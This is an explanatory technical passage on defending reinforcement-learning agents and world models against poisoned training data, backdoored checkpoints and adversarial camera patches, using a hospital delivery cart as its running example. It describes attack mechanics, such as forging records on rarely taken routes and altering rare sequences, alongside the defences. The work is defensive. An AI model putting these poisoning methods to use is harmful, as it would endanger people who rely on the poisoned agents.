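Ye, He and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* that their guarantees are the first for agents that learn a model from corrupted transitions. They measure corruption by how much the attacker changes the probability of any next state, relative to its true probability. Lowering the chance of a crash from 30% to 5% counts as 1 − 5/30, or 0.83, for each affected trip. The total corruption C is the sum over all trips, so 20 such trips make C about 16.7.

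For a fixed log, their method works as follows:

1. Give less weight to records from unfamiliar situations, where one forgery has more influence.
2. Find the model that best explains the weighted records, and keep every other model that explains them almost as well. The more corruption the designer expects, the wider this set has to be.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst case over the models in the set.

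The corruption adds a loss of order C·H/(n·κ), where n is the number of recorded runs, H is the number of steps in each run, and κ measures how well the log covers the situations that distinguish one model from another. Ye and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an added loss below order C/(n·κ), so their method's bound is within a factor of H of the best possible.

The cart is most vulnerable on routes it seldom takes, because the coverage term κ is small there and the bound is larger. An attacker would therefore target such a route. If 20 of the 200 trips in the cart's log are on the ramp, κ is 0.1, and altering all 20 gives a bound of 16.7/(200 × 0.1), or about 0.83, when returns range from 0 to 1. If 100 of the 200 trips are on the ramp, altering 20 of them gives a bound of only about 0.17. These figures leave out constant factors.

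For an agent that keeps learning as it acts, the total shortfall over T trips grows roughly like √T + C, where C measures the total corruption in its data. Over 10,000 trips, a C of 100 would add about as much shortfall as ordinary learning does. But if an attacker alters a tenth of the log every night, C grows in proportion to T, and the average shortfall per trip does not approach zero.

The designer has to guess C in advance. A high guess weakens the guarantee, which no longer holds if the real corruption exceeds the guess. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) removes the need to guess for small environments with finitely many states. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can change anything in a fraction ε of the learning episodes. It proves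 that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order ε, and presents one that achieves order ε^(1/4) however large the false rewards are. When ε is 1%, these orders are 0.01 and 0.32, ignoring constants.

Deep world models break several assumptions behind the result of Ye and colleagues. The theorem requires the true dynamics to be one of the candidate models, and a neural network may not be able to represent them exactly. It also requires every candidate to give each next state a probability within a fixed factor of the true one. But TD-MPC2 predicts a single next state, so two models that differ even slightly put all their probability on different states, and the ratio between their probabilities has no limit. The theorem also assumes the attacker can't record an outcome that is impossible in reality, but someone with write access to the log could enter a crash in a corridor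 where the cart never crashes.

The method is also impractical for large networks because it searches through all the candidate models. Ye and colleagues suggest estimating the uncertainty from several models trained with different random seeds, but leave a practical algorithm to future work.

### Limiting what each record can do

Developers can reduce the problem of shared records by dividing the data. In an earlier method called COPA, each recorded run goes to only one of many separately trained policies, and the policies vote. Suppose 40 of 50 policies choose the corridor and 10 choose the ramp. Each forged run can influence only one policy, and an attacker has to change at least 15 votes to produce a tie, so 14 forged runs can't change the decision.

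Forgeries scattered over the whole log could still affect every policy. SWAAP altered 500 records, enough to put ten in each of 50 parts of a log. A hospital could instead train one model per cart. An attacker with access to one cart's log would then control only one vote, but each model would have less data to learn from.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no small group of records can change the result much. If J is the return after training on clean data, the method guarantees a return of at least e^(−ε)(J − bδ) after poisoning, where b is the highest possible return, and ε and δ describe how much influence the permitted number of forgeries can have. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the agent keeps at least about 61% of J.

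In their experiments, the agent was guaranteed to lose no more than half its return with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. SWAAP usually poisons 10%, which would exceed that limit. Half the return may also be too little for a hospital, and J may already be lower than normal because it is the return of an agent trained with the added noise.

The method has been applied to agents that learn a policy directly. In principle it should extend to world models, because the guarantee holds through any later calculation that does not reuse the private data, and planning does not reuse it. Nobody appears to have tested whether a world model trained with the noise the method requires would still be accurate enough to plan with.

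### Tests with deliberate poisoning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a standard pessimistic method that lowers the estimated value of actions the data don't support. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) attacked CQL by finding rare sequences of behaviour, such as turns in a log of mostly straight driving, and altering them to resemble common ones. The table shows average returns when they changed 1% of the data, altering each affected record by at most 5% of its size. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions.

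| Task | CQL, clean | CQL, poisoned | Cloning, clean | Cloning, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,132 | 438 | 744 | 107 |
| Hopper | 3,158 | 380 | 3,450 | 384 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,822 | 626 | 4,017 | 516 |
| Carla driving | 191 | 61 | 384 | 128 |

CQL's return fell by 84% to 93% when an attacker could also use a trained agent's internal features to find the rare sequences. Pessimism keeps an agent close to its data, which doesn't help if the data no longer contain the manoeuvre the agent needs.

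An effect this large should be replicated. Behavior cloning has no value estimates that could spread an error, so it is unclear why such small changes to 1% of the records would reduce its return on Hopper by nearly 90%.

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that even perfect filtering might not be enough. When the researchers removed exactly the records to which they had added random noise, CQL and other methods did not fully recover, especially with a small dataset, because the removal left harmful gaps in the sequences. Their method instead finds and repairs damaged records using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. It brought performance close to the level reached with clean data and also helped against changes chosen to lower an agent's estimated value. However, those changes were not designed to evade the repair, and forgeries as inconspicuous as SWAAP's might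 be harder to find.

All these agents learned values or actions from the data without planning in a world model. Hu and colleagues did attack world models, but as defences they tried only detectors and a method that discards badly fitting records, not ensembles or robust planning. In their survey, Liu and colleagues found no benchmark that tests a world model's predictions under attack. They point out that a defence might restore the right actions while leaving false dynamics in the model.

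### Predictors from independent sources

The hospital could get a second forecast from a model with different training data, a different base checkpoint and a different camera. If the planner uses the lower of the two values for each route, an attacker who controls one model can't raise the ramp's value above the clean model's prediction. The ramp scores 10.4 in the poisoned model and 2.4 in the clean one, so the planner uses 2.4 and chooses the corridor.

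This rule fails if the attacker makes the safe route look bad. If the poisoned model puts the corridor's value at 2.3, the lower values are 2.3 for the corridor and 2.4 for the ramp, and the cart takes the ramp. With three independent models, the planner could use the median value, which a single corrupted model can't push outside the range of the other two models' values.

An independent predictor can be a simple physics formula. A cart braking on a downward slope of angle θ stops after v²/(2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)) metres, where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor, and g is 9.81 m/s². At 1 metre per second on a 5-degree ramp with μ = 0.1, that is 4.1 metres, compared with half a metre in the poisoned forecast. The formula has no training data to poison, but someone could still falsify μ. If μ were changed to 0.2, the formula would give 0.45 metres and seem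 to confirm the poisoned forecast.

Independent forecasts address forged records, backdoored checkpoints and corrupted simulators. Defending against altered camera images also requires independent sensors. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing camera data with data from laser scanners, motion sensors and maps, and checking that the readings are physically consistent before they enter the world model.

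A small trusted dataset can serve as an independent source during training. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to compare recorded runs with a trusted set and gives more weight to the runs that resemble it. The method doesn't require knowing how the attacker poisoned the data. But it could also give too little weight to unpoisoned records of rare events, such as long slides on the ramp, if the trusted set contains no such events.

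### Short forecasts and frequent observation

Looking only a few steps ahead limits how much errors can accumulate, and observing again after every action helps a planner recover when camera images are briefly misleading.

Neither measure helps much against a false forecast about the next step, or against a patch or trigger that reappears in every new image. TD-MPC2 replans after each action, but SWAAP still cut its return by up to 25% with three-step forecasts, and the patch used by Duan and colleagues cut it by more than 90%.

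A shorter planning horizon can also create danger. If the cart would crash five seconds after entering the ramp, a planner with a two-second horizon would predict only fast progress. It would have to rely on a learned estimate of what comes later, which may come from the same poisoned model.

### Limits on actions and reversible steps

A speed limiter in the cart's motors doesn't rely on forecasts, so it works whether the dangerous command comes from poisoned records, a backdoor or a false document. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so limiting the cart to half a metre per second would cut its slide on the wet ramp from 4.1 metres to about 1 metre.

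An attacker can still cause harm with permitted actions. In the experiments with corrupted simulators, a TurtleBot crashed by driving forward when it should have waited. More flexible limits can prevent some of these accidents. Control barrier functions, for example, use a system's dynamics to calculate which actions will keep it in a safe region. But if those dynamics come from the poisoned model, the safe region is wrong. Liu and colleagues recommend checking the whole planned path rather than only the next action. This catches more dangers but makes the check depend on predictions again.

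Reversible steps let the agent discover an error before it becomes serious. An agent asked to delete a database table could rename it and wait a month. Any report that ran in that time and needed the table would fail, and someone could restore the old name, but a month's wait could miss a report that runs once a year. Taking reversible steps guards against a tampered manual as long as the agent doesn't rely on the same manual to decide what is reversible.

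The cart could make 20 trial runs down the ramp with no medicine on board, and the hospital could reject the route after three crashes. A ramp with a true crash rate of 30% would fail this test 96% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would fail 8% of the time. These trials can expose a large error from forged records or a bad simulator, but not a small error about a rare danger or a backdoor whose trigger is absent.

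### A fallback controller

If the planner seems unreliable, a simpler controller can take over. Liu and colleagues list stopping, slowing down, replanning, gathering more sensor data and handing control to a person as possible responses. The hospital's fallback could be a hand-written program that follows a line painted along the corridor. Because it uses neither the world model nor its encoder, forged records and backdoored checkpoints can't affect it, though someone could still tamper with the line or the sensor that reads it.

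Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. If the cart switches only when its model's estimated uncertainty is high, a false forecast with low estimated uncertainty will leave the planner in control. Liu and colleagues also warn that a handover has to allow for the possibility that a person trusts the planner too much to intervene.

The fallback must also be safe from wherever the cart is when the fallback takes over. Stopping is a good response in the corridor, but braking on the wet ramp makes the cart slide. The hospital could avoid that situation with a fixed rule that closes the ramp whenever a moisture sensor detects water. An attacker could then wet the sensor to keep the ramp closed, which would slow deliveries, or disable the sensor to keep the ramp open, which would be worse. Closing the ramp when the sensor sends no signal would also protect against a broken or disconnected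 sensor, but not one that falsely reports a dry floor.
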